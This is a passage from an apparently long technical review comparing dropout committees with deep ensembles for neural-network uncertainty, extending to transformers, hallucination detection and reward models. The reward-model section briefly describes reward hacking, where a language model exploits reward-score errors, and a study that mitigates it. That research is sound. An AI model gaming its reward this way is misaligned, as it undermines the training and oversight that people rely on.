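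Three of the test beams were also thicker than 2.6 mm, the upper limit Chavare gives for the simulations. The ensemble's bands were about three and a half times as wide for these beams as for the other two, while the dropout bands were slightly narrower on average. The dropout bands in the gap experiments by Djupskås and colleagues were similarly flat. Chavare attributes the ensemble's widening to one network that trained badly, with an error of 6.69% compared with about 2.5% for the others. The wider bands may therefore have been luck rather than a reliable response to unfamiliar beams.

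Chavare's result is good evidence that an ensemble can be badly overconfident, but weaker evidence that dropout was well calibrated. Displacement changes gradually over time, so the 505 tests of coverage, which come from only five curves, are not independent. The dropout bands also had full coverage against a target of 95%, which suggests that they were somewhat too wide.

### Turbulence, pulse signals and binary classifiers

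Grogan, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in an earlier engineering study, *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*. They trained small networks to reproduce the coefficients of a turbulence model, using 80,000 noise-free examples with two inputs each, and tested them on 490,000 points. An ensemble of 40 networks had a typical error of 0.00043, compared with 0.00124 for a dropout committee with 150 passes. In one region, however, the ensemble's error was about 0.018 while its standard deviation was 0.006. By contrast, the dropout committee's spread was much larger than its errors.

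Grogan and colleagues give their dropout rate as 0.1%. The network had 40 hidden units, so at that rate about 96% of masks would drop no hidden units. The large spread they report suggests the actual rate may have been 10%. They caution that larger networks would probably show less variation under dropout.

On medical signals, the two methods were much closer. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) used pulse recordings from optical sensors like those in smartwatches to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and to estimate blood pressure. They ran both tasks on AlexNet and a larger ResNet, with a dropout rate of 5%.

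The table gives the AUC for detecting atrial fibrillation, where higher is better, and the average error in systolic blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, where lower is better. Calibration error measures the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy for atrial fibrillation, and between predicted uncertainty and actual error for blood pressure. Calibration errors can be compared only within a row.

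| Task and network | Accuracy, dropout | Accuracy, ensemble | Calibration error, dropout | Calibration error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, AlexNet | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Atrial fibrillation, ResNet | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.087 | 0.074 |
| Blood pressure, same patients as in training, AlexNet | 10.25 | 10.25 | 0.085 | 0.025 |
| Blood pressure, same patients as in training, ResNet | 8.38 | 8.64 | 0.062 | 0.103 |
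| Blood pressure, new patients, AlexNet | 12.43 | 12.37 | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| Blood pressure, new patients, ResNet | 12.54 | 12.32 | 0.058 | 0.041 |

Changing the network could change which method was better calibrated. The ensemble did slightly better on new patients, but Bench and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from that test because their recalibration methods gave unexpected results on it. They suggest that a higher dropout rate might have produced a clearer difference between the two methods.

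*Calibrated and uncertain?* compared 20 networks with 200 dropout passes on artificial two-input data with known class probabilities. The two classes overlapped, so even a perfect classifier would be right only about 74% of the time. Both methods were reasonably well calibrated where training data were plentiful. Far from the data, both usually gave one class a probability near 1, with a standard deviation near zero. A Gaussian process gave the two classes nearly equal probabilities there, with high uncertainty.

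Hein and colleagues' theorem on ReLU networks helps to explain this shared failure. Far from the data, one member's class scores may differ by 20 and another's by 200, but the softmax turns both gaps into a probability of almost 1. If the members favour the same class, their predictions are therefore nearly identical. When the researchers replaced the ReLU units with tanh units, the ensemble's uncertainty rose far from the data on one of the two datasets, given at least 1,000 training examples, but the dropout committee's did not.

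### Why the comparisons disagree

A larger ensemble doesn't necessarily give better uncertainty estimates. The turbulence ensemble had 40 networks and was still overconfident in places, and *Calibrated and uncertain?* found no significant difference between ensembles of five to 50 networks. Most of the gain in accuracy also comes from the first few networks. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on ImageNet, the error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten. Adding networks averages out differences between training runs but doesn't correct errors common to all of them.

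Learning the dropout rate probably isn't the main reason for the wide dropout spread either, since Grogan and colleagues also got a wide spread with a fixed rate. Chavare didn't train a fixed-rate committee for comparison, so we can't tell from the crash study how much the learned rates contributed.

The task seems to matter more. The crash and turbulence problems each had two inputs, no noise, and training data spread fairly evenly over the range, so nearly all the separate networks could settle on almost the same function, including its errors. Image classification leaves more room for different solutions, and separate training produced more useful disagreement there. Having few inputs isn't enough to make ensembles overconfident, because Djupskås and colleagues' separately trained networks diverged in a gap between data points even with one input. The evenly spread training data is probably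 part of the cause.

The choice of measure can also reverse the result. In the crash study, dropout had better coverage, but across the five tests the correlation between band width and error was only about 0.03 for dropout, compared with about 0.83 for the ensemble. Five tests are too few for a firm conclusion, and the badly trained network increased both the ensemble's error and its band width.

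The right measure depends on what the user will do with the uncertainty. Weiss and Tonella describe a supervisor, a component that rejects a network's risky predictions and hands control to a safe fallback. It needs a score that rises with the chance of a mistake, even if the score isn't a correct probability. An engineer setting a safety margin needs error bars of the right width. Rescaling the uncertainty estimates, as Ledda and colleagues did, can correct the average width of the error bars but not a poor ranking of the predictions by uncertainty.

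If the user needs only calibrated confidence on familiar data, a single network may be enough. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) tested a network that compares each image's features with a learned prototype for each class. They rescaled its confidence using held-out data. Its calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.010, against 0.044 to 0.102 for the comparison methods, which included MC dropout. The ten comparison methods didn't include deep ensembles, so the result doesn't show that one network can replace several.

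### Options between one network and several

Masksembles, a 2021 method, uses a small set of fixed masks during both training and prediction. Ray and Srivastava describe it as a middle ground between MC dropout and deep ensembles. The user controls how much the masks overlap, from complete overlap, where all the members are the same network, to no overlap, where they are nearly separate networks inside one large network.

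A committee with four fixed dropout masks needs four passes to score an input, and all its members train in one run. Each member is trained as a fixed network, whereas a member drawn by random dropout may never have appeared during training. Graham and colleagues found that using a short list of masks left some weights untrained, which damaged the full network. In a committee, an untrained weight does no harm because no member uses it.

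Masksembles requires either a wider network or smaller members. Suppose an ordinary network has 400 units per hidden layer. If each mask keeps half the units, each layer needs 800 units to give every member 400, which quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers. Four masks with no overlap would need 1,600 units per layer. With four members, each also trains on only about a quarter of the examples in each epoch, although weights that several members share train more often.

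In BatchEnsemble, each member adjusts the shared weights with its own multipliers. In member m, the weight from unit j to unit i is

wᵢⱼ × rᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ × sⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾,

where wᵢⱼ is the shared weight and r and s are the trained multipliers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, but each member adds only 2,000 multipliers. A dropout mask also multiplies units by member-specific numbers, but those numbers are random and many are zero. In the timings by Zamyatin and colleagues, BatchEnsemble saved far more storage than training time.

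Snapshot ensembles take their members from different points in one training run. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, repeatedly falls and then jumps back up. The user saves the weights at the end of each cycle, when the network has settled on a solution, and the next jump moves it towards another. Training four snapshots takes about as long as training one network for the same total number of epochs, but prediction requires storing four networks and running each input through all of them.

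The members of a snapshot ensemble are less varied than separately trained networks. Fort and colleagues tested a closely related method with three 50-epoch cycles in each run. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks from different cycles disagreed significantly less than networks from separate runs. The researchers also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and showed them photographs of house numbers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions was 0.153 for networks saved during one run and 0.384 for networks from separate runs.

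A hybrid, like the one Pop and Fulop used for active learning, draws a dropout committee from each of a few separately trained networks. Fort and colleagues found that sampling variants around each network and training more networks both improved results, with the larger benefit coming from more networks. For numerical predictions, if every network makes the same number of passes, the total variance splits into two parts:

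total variance = average variance within each network + variance between the networks' averages.

Suppose three networks predict average temperatures of 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the dropout passes within each network have a variance of 1. The variance between networks is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7, so the total is about 3.7. A dropout committee from any one network would miss almost three-quarters of the total. A user can therefore train two or three networks once to check whether a single dropout committee is adequate. Separate training is probably worth the extra computation if most of the variance is between networks. If little of it is, more networks would add little to the uncertainty estimate, though they may all still share an error.

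A hybrid of two networks with 25 passes each needs as many passes as one committee of 50, and only one extra training run. Gillis and Trappenberg rate full deep ensembles as the strongest general choice for uncertainty, but the crash and turbulence results are a reason to check the ensembles' error bars on held-out data too. The table assumes four members for Masksembles, BatchEnsemble and snapshots.

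| Option | Training | Weights to store | Passes per input | Most suitable budget and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recalibrated network | 1 run | 1 set | 1 | Very little computing power; calibrated confidence on familiar data |
| Dropout committee | 1 run | 1 set | 20–50 | Frequent retraining; ranking a pool of moderate size |
| Masksembles | 1 run of a wider network | 1 larger set | 4 | One training run, but many inputs to score |
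| BatchEnsemble | Almost as long as 4 runs | Slightly more than 1 set | 4 | Little storage, but ample time for training |
| Snapshots | About 1 run | 4 sets | 4 | One training run, ample storage, and a network without dropout |
| Two or three dropout networks | 2–3 runs | 2–3 sets | 20–50 in total | A moderate training budget; checking what one committee misses |
| Five separate networks | 5 runs | 5 sets | 5 | Infrequent retraining; high accuracy, drifting data or many predictions |

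## Applying dropout committees to transformers and language models

A dropout committee would save the most computation for models that take a great deal of it to train, such as large language models. But developers usually train these models without dropout, so randomly removing units disrupts a network that has not learned to work without them. Published tests mostly use smaller models. They support using disagreement among committee members as an aid in some training procedures, but give little direct evidence that it detects false answers.

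### Where dropout acts in a transformer

A transformer turns each token of a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, then passes the embeddings through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how both parts add their results to a running state that later blocks use.

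Dropout can act on a transformer's embeddings, attention layers or feed-forward layers. In the embeddings and feed-forward layers, it sets individual numbers to zero, much as in other networks. In attention, it usually removes attention weights, which determine how much one token draws on another. Suppose a token draws on three others with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a dropout rate of 0.1, one pass in ten loses the largest weight, and the token draws on the other two instead.

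A dropout mask on attention weights needs an entry for every pair of tokens, so its size depends on the length of the text. Joint scores require the same mask across the whole pool, which is awkward when texts differ in length. Feed-forward layers have a fixed width, so a user can apply one mask to every token of every text.

### Why large language models train without dropout

BERT, GPT-2 and T5, widely used early transformers, were trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. No dropout is reported for more recent open models such as LLaMA, according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025). Large models typically train on each piece of text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit, the problem dropout was meant to solve.

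Liu, Bauer and Manning trained BERT and two sizes of the Pythia language model with and without dropout to test whether it still helps. Without dropout, the models predicted text better, the Pythia models did better on grammar, and the BERT models did better at answering questions. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it at all. The largest model had 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models, but developers of larger models already train without dropout.

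The researchers also found that one of two methods for changing a stored fact worked better on models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. If so, applying a dropout mask to a network trained without dropout may remove the only copy.

If a model's settings give a dropout rate of zero, turning on its dropout layers does nothing, and every committee member gives the same output. The user also has to raise the rate, and may then need the repairs for networks trained without dropout. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller dataset, often uses dropout again because it goes through the data several times. Liu, Bauer and Manning fine-tuned with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.15. A fine-tuned classifier is therefore a more natural candidate for a dropout committee than a language model straight from pretraining.

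### Accuracy with dropout on in 19 models

Caiado and Hahsler tested how well transformers tolerate masks in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, from March 2026. They fine-tuned each of 19 models, which had about 4 to 355 million weights, on 800 true-or-false items. For half of the items, the models judged whether an answer to a factual question was correct, which the researchers call memory. For the other half, they judged whether a continuation of an everyday scene was plausible, which the researchers call reasoning. Each model was then run 100 times on 200 further items at each of five settings. The table gives average accuracy over all 19 models.

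| Dropout rate in attention | Dropout rate in feed-forward layers | Memory | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

With both dropout rates at 0.1, ten of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. Accuracy fell most, from 0.735 to 0.497, for a version of RoBERTa specialised for answering questions. Half of the items were true, so 0.497 is no better than guessing. ALBERT fell from 0.640 to 0.489, and the larger of two DeBERTa models fell from 0.800 to 0.700.

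The paper's abstract calls the loss severe for all ten, but the fifth-largest loss was only 4.4 percentage points. The averages imply that the 14 models outside the worst five gained about two points on average. A few models therefore account for most of the loss, and a user can't predict which ones from size alone.

Caiado and Hahsler conclude that dropout harms memory much more than reasoning. The table doesn't support that conclusion, because average reasoning accuracy was close to 0.5, the level of guessing, even with dropout off, so dropout could hardly lower it.

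Two measurements suggest that dropout was not always on or off as intended. ALBERT's accuracy varied between passes with dropout set to off, when all passes should be identical, so one of its dropout layers may have stayed on. GPT-Neo's accuracy didn't vary at all with dropout set to on, which may mean that the masks barely affect its accuracy or that dropout was never active. Comparing the raw probabilities from two GPT-Neo passes would distinguish these two explanations.

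The study also scored each pass separately and then averaged the 100 accuracies, whereas a dropout committee averages the predictions first. If 60 of 100 passes get an item right, the item counts as 0.6 in this study, but a majority vote would get it right. Averaging the predictions first might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, though probably not for RoBERTa. Its accuracy varied between passes with a standard deviation of 0.031, close to the 0.035 expected from guessing on 200 items.

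Most importantly, Caiado and Hahsler measured accuracy and its stability, but not whether disagreement was higher on the items that a model got wrong. Their results are a good reason to check accuracy before using a committee, but they don't show whether its uncertainty estimates are useful.

### Using the spread to adjust attention

Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, use dropout to change how a transformer computes its answer, in addition to measuring the spread of its answers. They work with BERT-type classifiers and apply rates of 0.1 to the embeddings, 0.2 to attention and 0.3 to the feed-forward layers. For each token, they calculate the standard deviation of every number in its embedding over the passes so far, then average these into one score, U. In the next pass, they multiply the token's raw attention scores by

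exp(−λU),

where λ is a constant chosen on development data. A softmax then turns the raw scores into attention weights.

In the default version, U belongs to the token receiving information, so all of its attention scores shrink by the same factor and its attention becomes more even. For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If λU is 0.5, the scores become 1.21 and 0, and the weights become 0.77 and 0.23.

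U probably does not measure lack of knowledge. Dropout at rate p gives an embedding value z a standard deviation of |z|√(p/(1 − p)), which is |z|/3 when p = 0.1. If U comes straight from the embedding layer's dropout, it mainly measures how large the token's embedding values are. Hossain and colleagues tested for this artefact, including by rescaling the embeddings, but the formula holds for any trained embedding.

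The method reduced the average calibration error across three language tasks from 0.1072 with ordinary BERT to 0.0964, which was also lower than the average with standard MC dropout. The abstract gives an average reduction of about 20%, but these two averages differ by 10%. The largest improvement was on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The error there fell from 0.0816 to 0.0638.

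Temperature scaling divides the class scores by one constant fitted on held-out data. It needs only one forward pass, and it gave lower calibration error than UAT-LITE on data similar to the training data. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, because they found the combination the most reliable way to decide which predictions to accept on texts unlike the training data.

### Choosing what a smaller model should learn

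In distillation, a small language model (the student) usually learns from a larger one (the teacher). The teacher is sometimes wrong, and imitating its mistakes can overwrite what the student had right. *Distilling What Matters*, by Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, uses dropout disagreement to decide when the student should ignore the teacher.

The method turns on all dropout layers in both the teacher and the student, sets attention dropout to 0.1 whatever the original setting, and usually makes three passes. It then scores each text by its average mutual information per token. It skips a training step if the teacher's score is high and the student's is low, each compared with that model's own recent scores. Because only relative scores matter, the spread across passes doesn't need to have the right absolute size.

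Two teachers, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, showed some disagreement between passes on all 500 texts tested. The probability of the top token moved by about 0.07 to 0.08 between passes. This shows that the masks affect the output, but any random disturbance would too. A more informative test compared the factual quality of the teacher's text when the rule rejected it and when it didn't. On a scale of 0 to 100, a language model judge gave the rejected text an average score of 25.2 and the other text 28.6. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and a second test gave p = 0.26. Sengupta and colleagues therefore don't claim that the rule specifically finds less factual text.

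When combined with the paper's own training loss, the rule still raised the average ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, by 0.5 to 2.9 points for all five students. But with forward KL, the most common distillation loss, it lowered the average for all five.

Three passes increased the time for one epoch of instruction training by 42%, from 5,520 to 7,860 seconds. The increase for code was about 170%. The researchers consider this acceptable for distillation, which happens once before the student is used, but advise against the method for very large teachers and long texts.

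### Disagreement over words and over meaning

For a classifier, different top classes mean different answers. Text is harder to compare because many sequences of words can express the same answer, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", an example from Liang and colleagues. If half of a committee prefers one form and half the other, disagreement measured on tokens will be high even though every member gives the same price.

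Averaging token scores over an answer can also hide a serious disagreement. If members agree on every token of a 200-token answer except one, a year, on which they split evenly between two dates, the mutual information is 0.693 nats on that token but only 0.0035 when averaged over the answer. Keeping the individual token scores avoids this. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calculates them from 100 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. It also confirms that the scores rise with the dropout rate, so scores from different rates aren't directly comparable.

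Token scores are easiest to use on existing text. All members can process the same text, and each can compute probabilities for every token in one pass because the earlier tokens are already known. If the members generate their own answers, these may differ early on. Later tokens then follow different text, so comparing the answers position by position no longer makes sense.

Generating separate answers also takes much longer. A transformer produces one token at a time, so 20 members that each generate a 500-token answer produce 10,000 tokens in total. Each member must also keep the same mask for its whole answer, because if the mask changes at every token, the text doesn't come from a single member.

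A more common approach leaves dropout off and samples several answers from the same model, choosing each token at random according to its probability. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) explains how to turn these answers into a score called semantic entropy. The user groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ꜀ q꜀ log₂ q꜀,

where q꜀ is the share of answers in group c. If three of five answers mean Paris and two mean Lyon, the score is 0.97 bits. It would be zero if all five agreed and 2.32 if all five differed. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) cites 2023 work by Kuhn and colleagues in which semantic entropy predicted the accuracy of answers better than token-level scores.

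Semantic entropy requires generating ten times as much text as usual and comparing the meaning of each pair of answers, which is 45 pairs for ten answers, according to *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025). If the comparison model classifies two matching short answers as different, the score is too high.

Sampling answers also measures something different from dropout disagreement. It keeps the weights fixed, so it measures the uncertainty in one network's predictions, which the mutual information score subtracts. A request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 has several correct answers, and a model that has learned them all may still give a different one each time. Liang and colleagues describe the opposite failure, a mathematics question on which the sampled answers agreed but were wrong, so semantic entropy was low.

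In principle, a user could also group a dropout committee's answers by meaning. Separating disagreement between members from uncertainty within each member would require several answers from each member's dropout mask. Ten masks with five answers each would take 50 generations, five times as many as ordinary sampling with ten answers.

### Tests on false answers

The closest test of this idea, *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025), uses noise instead of dropout. It adds noise to some of a language model's weights, or equivalently to the values of its hidden units, while the model generates several answers. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues report that this detects false answers significantly better than ordinary sampling on a variety of datasets and models, without retraining. This suggests that varying the network adds information beyond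 what sampling different words provides, so dropout is worth testing for the same purpose. However, random masks may disturb a model more than a carefully chosen amount of noise.

*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses dropout in a separate classifier, a small fine-tuned DeBERTa model that judges answers written by another model. This avoids repeated text generation. Twenty passes through the classifier raised its accuracy from 91.3% to 93.2%, which removes about a fifth of its errors. However, because the gain is in accuracy, it may come from averaging the predictions instead of using their disagreement.

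### Small adapters instead of masks

An ensemble, the main alternative to a dropout committee, can also need much less storage when it is built from a language model. Instead of retraining the whole model for each member, a user can freeze it and train a low-rank adapter, a pair of small weight tables whose product is added to a large one. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Ten adapters add about 4% to the storage for that table, whereas ten full networks would need ten times the storage.

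In the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, MC dropout and an ensemble of separately trained adapters both need ten passes per input, so dropout saves only nine short fine-tuning runs. It saves much more when every ensemble member requires complete training. The adapters still share all the frozen weights, so an ensemble of them can repeat the original model's mistakes. Dropout applied only within an adapter has the same limitation, but it doesn't disturb the frozen network, and the adapter can learn to tolerate the dropout masks during fine-tuning.

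Samplawski and colleagues found temperature scaling competitive with specialised Bayesian adapters on the usual tests of calibration. On one dataset, the differences between methods disappeared as the training set grew. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead learn a probability distribution over a single adapter's weights. This adapter takes about 1.2 times as long to train as an ordinary one, and they report reductions in calibration error of up to 84%.

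### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to produce answers with higher scores. If the scores contain errors, the language model can learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies one such error, in which equally good answers get different scores. On a question about Wimbledon, one popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles in the year in question. Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

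Their remedy is to give near-equal answers the same reward. They make four passes through the reward model at a dropout rate of 0.02 and calculate the standard deviation σ of each answer's score. For two answers whose scores differ by d, they estimate the probability that the true difference is smaller than a chosen gap Δ:

P = Φ((Δ − d)/s) − Φ((−Δ − d)/s), with s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Answers go into one group only if P exceeds a threshold for every pair in it. Each group then gets a whole-number reward according to its rank.

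With Δ = 10, a threshold of 0.8 and s = 5, two answers whose scores differ by 2 have P = 0.94 and can share a group. If their scores differ by 8, P is 0.66 and they stay apart. Greater uncertainty can also keep answers apart. Raising s to 20 lowers P to 0.38 for a difference of 2, and once s exceeds about 7.8, even answers with identical scores can't share a group. The formula therefore groups answers that are confidently similar and leaves those with the most uncertain scores in separate groups with different rewards.

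Grouping made all four reward models tested less likely to rank one of two equally good answers above the other, but somewhat worse at telling good answers from bad. One of the models, GRM, treated 79% of equally good pairs as equal, up from 41%, but ranked 83% of unequal pairs correctly, down from 97%. Simply averaging the four dropout scores did not help.

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model with the grouped rewards. In one experiment, they deliberately built a reward model that also favoured hedging words such as "possibly". Training on its raw scores filled the answers with these words, while grouped rewards limited their use and preserved performance on the main task. With the four existing reward models, grouping gave clearly better results in 10 of 24 comparisons and statistically clear losses in none. One run with grouped rewards collapsed on mathematics,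 as also happened with raw rewards. Training with grouped rewards took 15% longer.

These are the most practical results so far for dropout in language-model training, but they don't isolate what dropout contributes. Four passes give a very rough standard deviation, and more passes did not improve performance. If the spread is small compared with Δ, the method mostly just groups scores within a fixed distance of each other, and the main comparison doesn't include fixed-distance grouping on its own. Reward models are also usually trained without dropout. The researchers call their estimate useful in practice but not an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty.

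Another use of uncertainty is to lower the reward when the reward model is unsure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for this from a distribution of possible rewards r:

adjusted reward = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over that distribution and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. If the possible rewards are 4 and 8 with equal probability, the adjusted reward is 5.13 for β = 2. It approaches the average, 6, for large β and the worst case, 4, for small β. Existing rules for combining ensembles of reward models turn out to be special cases or approximations of this formula.

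A dropout committee could supply the possible rewards, but here the absolute size of their spread would matter. For small spreads, the penalty is about the variance divided by 2β, so doubling the standard deviation roughly quadruples it. The dropout rate would then partly determine which answers the language model learns to give.

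## Tuning and testing a dropout committee before relying on it

The user should choose the dropout rate carefully because it affects every use that depends on the size of the spread, from error bars to penalties on rewards. Even with a good rate, the members may not disagree about the right inputs, and only tests on examples with known answers can show whether they do. The user needs separate sets of such examples for choosing the rate, making any repairs and running the tests, all kept out of training, because a committee will look better than it is on examples that helped to tune it.

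### Searching for a dropout rate

Dropout at rate p gives a unit a standard deviation of √(p/(1 − p)) times its output, which is 23% at a rate of 0.05, 33% at 0.1 and 100% at 0.5. Training can offset part of the difference between rates by changing the weights, so the user has to train a network at each rate to find the final spread.

The usual method is to try a few rates and keep the one with the highest log-likelihood on held-out data. For a classifier, this is the average logarithm of the probability that the committee gives to the correct class. For a numerical prediction with variance v and error e, each example contributes

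−½ ln(2πv) − e²/(2v).

If the error is 2 degrees, the contribution is −8.2 for a variance of 0.25, −2.1 for a variance of 4 and −3.2 for a variance of 100. It is highest when the variance equals the squared error.

Trying four dropout rates takes four training runs. If each of three layers has its own rate, there are 4³ = 64 combinations, which is too many to train for a large network.

### Learning the rate during training

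In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal and colleagues replace the search with gradient descent, which already trains the weights by repeatedly moving each one in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent can't tune the rate in ordinary dropout, because each unit is either on or off and a slightly higher rate usually leaves it unchanged. The paper's smooth switch, which Chavare used in the crash simulations, removes this obstacle by letting a unit be partly off. Suppose a unit's random number u is 0.9 and the constant s is 0.1. At a rate of 0.10, the switch value z is 0.50, so the unit is half off. At a rate of 0.11, z is 0.74. Because the network's output changes gradually with the rate, we can calculate during training whether a higher or lower rate would reduce the loss.

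The term in the loss that pushed Chavare's rates up also comes from this paper, where its strength depends on the amount of data. For a layer with K input units and N training examples, it is

−(K/N) H(p), with H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

With K = 1,000, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the term by 0.37 if there are 1,000 examples, but by only 0.004 if there are 100,000. The rate therefore stays high when data are scarce and falls as the dataset grows. A fixed rate can't adjust this way, which is why Osband and colleagues could construct cases where more data left the spread unchanged.

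Gal and colleagues trained networks on noisy points along a straight line. With ten points, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread of the committee's predictions also fell. The researchers measured the spread on inputs like the training ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether it rises in a gap in the training data. On MNIST, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew, while those in later layers changed little.

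The user can easily lose this dependence on the amount of data. Chavare gave the term a constant multiplier, which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. In active learning, N grows every round, so the user has to update the multiplier each time.

Learned dropout rates performed about as well as hand-tuned ones. On a street-scene task, predicted regions overlapped with the true ones by 65.8% without dropout, 67.2% with a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 and 67.4% with learned rates. Calibration improved too, and starting rates from 0.05 to 0.5 led to similar final rates. On nine regression datasets, learned rates had the better log-likelihood on four and a fixed rate had the better one on five. The researchers still needed validation data with learned rates, because they had to set the prior's length scale by hand for each dataset.

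Results on one of these datasets, which covers the energy use of buildings, show a weakness of log-likelihood as a guide. With learned rates, the score rose from −2.30 to −0.84 when the researchers finished fitting the noise estimate, although the prediction error stayed at 0.46. The fixed rate scored −1.48, so the noise estimate alone determined which method scored higher.

### How much small changes matter

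Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, found that a dropout rate of 0.1 worked best for every network they trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, 0.1 performed badly with ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and they had to use 0.05. When they trained LeNet-5, a much smaller network, on CIFAR-10 with a rate of 0.01, training accuracy was 10.3 percentage points higher than validation accuracy, a sign of overfitting. At 0.1 it was 1.4 points higher, and at 0.2 it was 7.7 points lower, a sign that dropout was preventing the network from fitting the data.

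Even after tuning, the results varied. The table compares averages of ten dropout passes with a single network trained with Adam, a standard training algorithm.

| Network and data | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, dropout | Calibration error, one network | Calibration error, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 67.7% | 0.021 | 0.087 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 67.9% | 72.2% | 0.262 | 0.140 |
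| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 82.9% | 0.082 | 0.166 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 66.4% | 65.6% | 0.064 | 0.012 |

Dropout doubled the calibration error of ResNet-18 on one dataset and cut it by four-fifths on the other. Where dropout did worse, the committee was usually underconfident, as too much random noise would make it. Osawa and colleagues call their ImageNet dropout rate "excessively tuned", so a user with less time for tuning should expect a worse result there. The dropout networks also had different training settings from the single networks, which may explain some of the differences.

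Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, examined where the uncertainty lies rather than its average size. They trained dropout networks on 800 points in two separate clusters and mapped the predicted uncertainty over the surrounding area. The maps were "highly inconsistent" when they varied the dropout rate, network size and training length. Someone watching only the training curves would have missed this, because the loss settled after about 500 epochs and showed no overfitting up to 10,000. The researchers compared the maps by eye, on one small problem.

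The evidence from error detection is more reassuring. Weiss and Tonella (2022) trained ten networks at each dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.9 on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They measured how well the committee's disagreement identified wrong answers using average precision, which is the share of real errors among the inputs ranked as most uncertain, averaged over different cut-offs. The rate made little difference on digits up to about 0.7, but results on CIFAR-10 began to decline at about 0.4. They recommend a rate of 0.2 to 0.3.

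A useless score has an average precision equal to the error rate, so a dropout rate that makes the network less accurate also raises this baseline. Average precision could therefore have hidden some decline in the ranking in this comparison. Still, the three studies are compatible, because changing the dropout rate can alter the size of the spread and its pattern far from the data while barely affecting the ranking of familiar inputs. A user who only ranks familiar inputs can start at a rate of 0.2, but one who needs error bars or warnings about unfamiliar inputs has to check both the size of the spread and its pattern far from the data.

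### Testing accuracy and ranking

The quickest tests need no further training. The first compares the accuracy of the averaged passes with that of the ordinary prediction, made with dropout off. Weiss and Tonella found the two within about a percentage point of each other on ordinary test data. If the averaged passes are clearly worse, the masks are damaging the network's predictions, as happened with the pretrained classifiers that Zeevi and colleagues tested.

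A small difference in accuracy between the averaged passes and the ordinary prediction may be due to chance. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, the averaged passes get 20 wrong that the ordinary prediction got right, and get 10 right that it got wrong. Accuracy falls by one percentage point. If each of these 30 changes were equally likely to go either way, the two counts would typically differ by about √30 ≈ 5.5, so a difference of 10 is only weak evidence that the averaged passes are less accurate.

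The next test is whether the error rate rises with disagreement. The user sorts the test inputs by score, divides them into equal bands and counts the errors in each. Here is an invented example with 1,000 inputs, of which the network gets 10% wrong:

| Disagreement band | Errors with a useful score | Errors with a useless score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 200 | 70 | 20 |
| Second 200 | 16 | 20 |
| Third 200 | 8 | 20 |
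| Fourth 200 | 4 | 20 |
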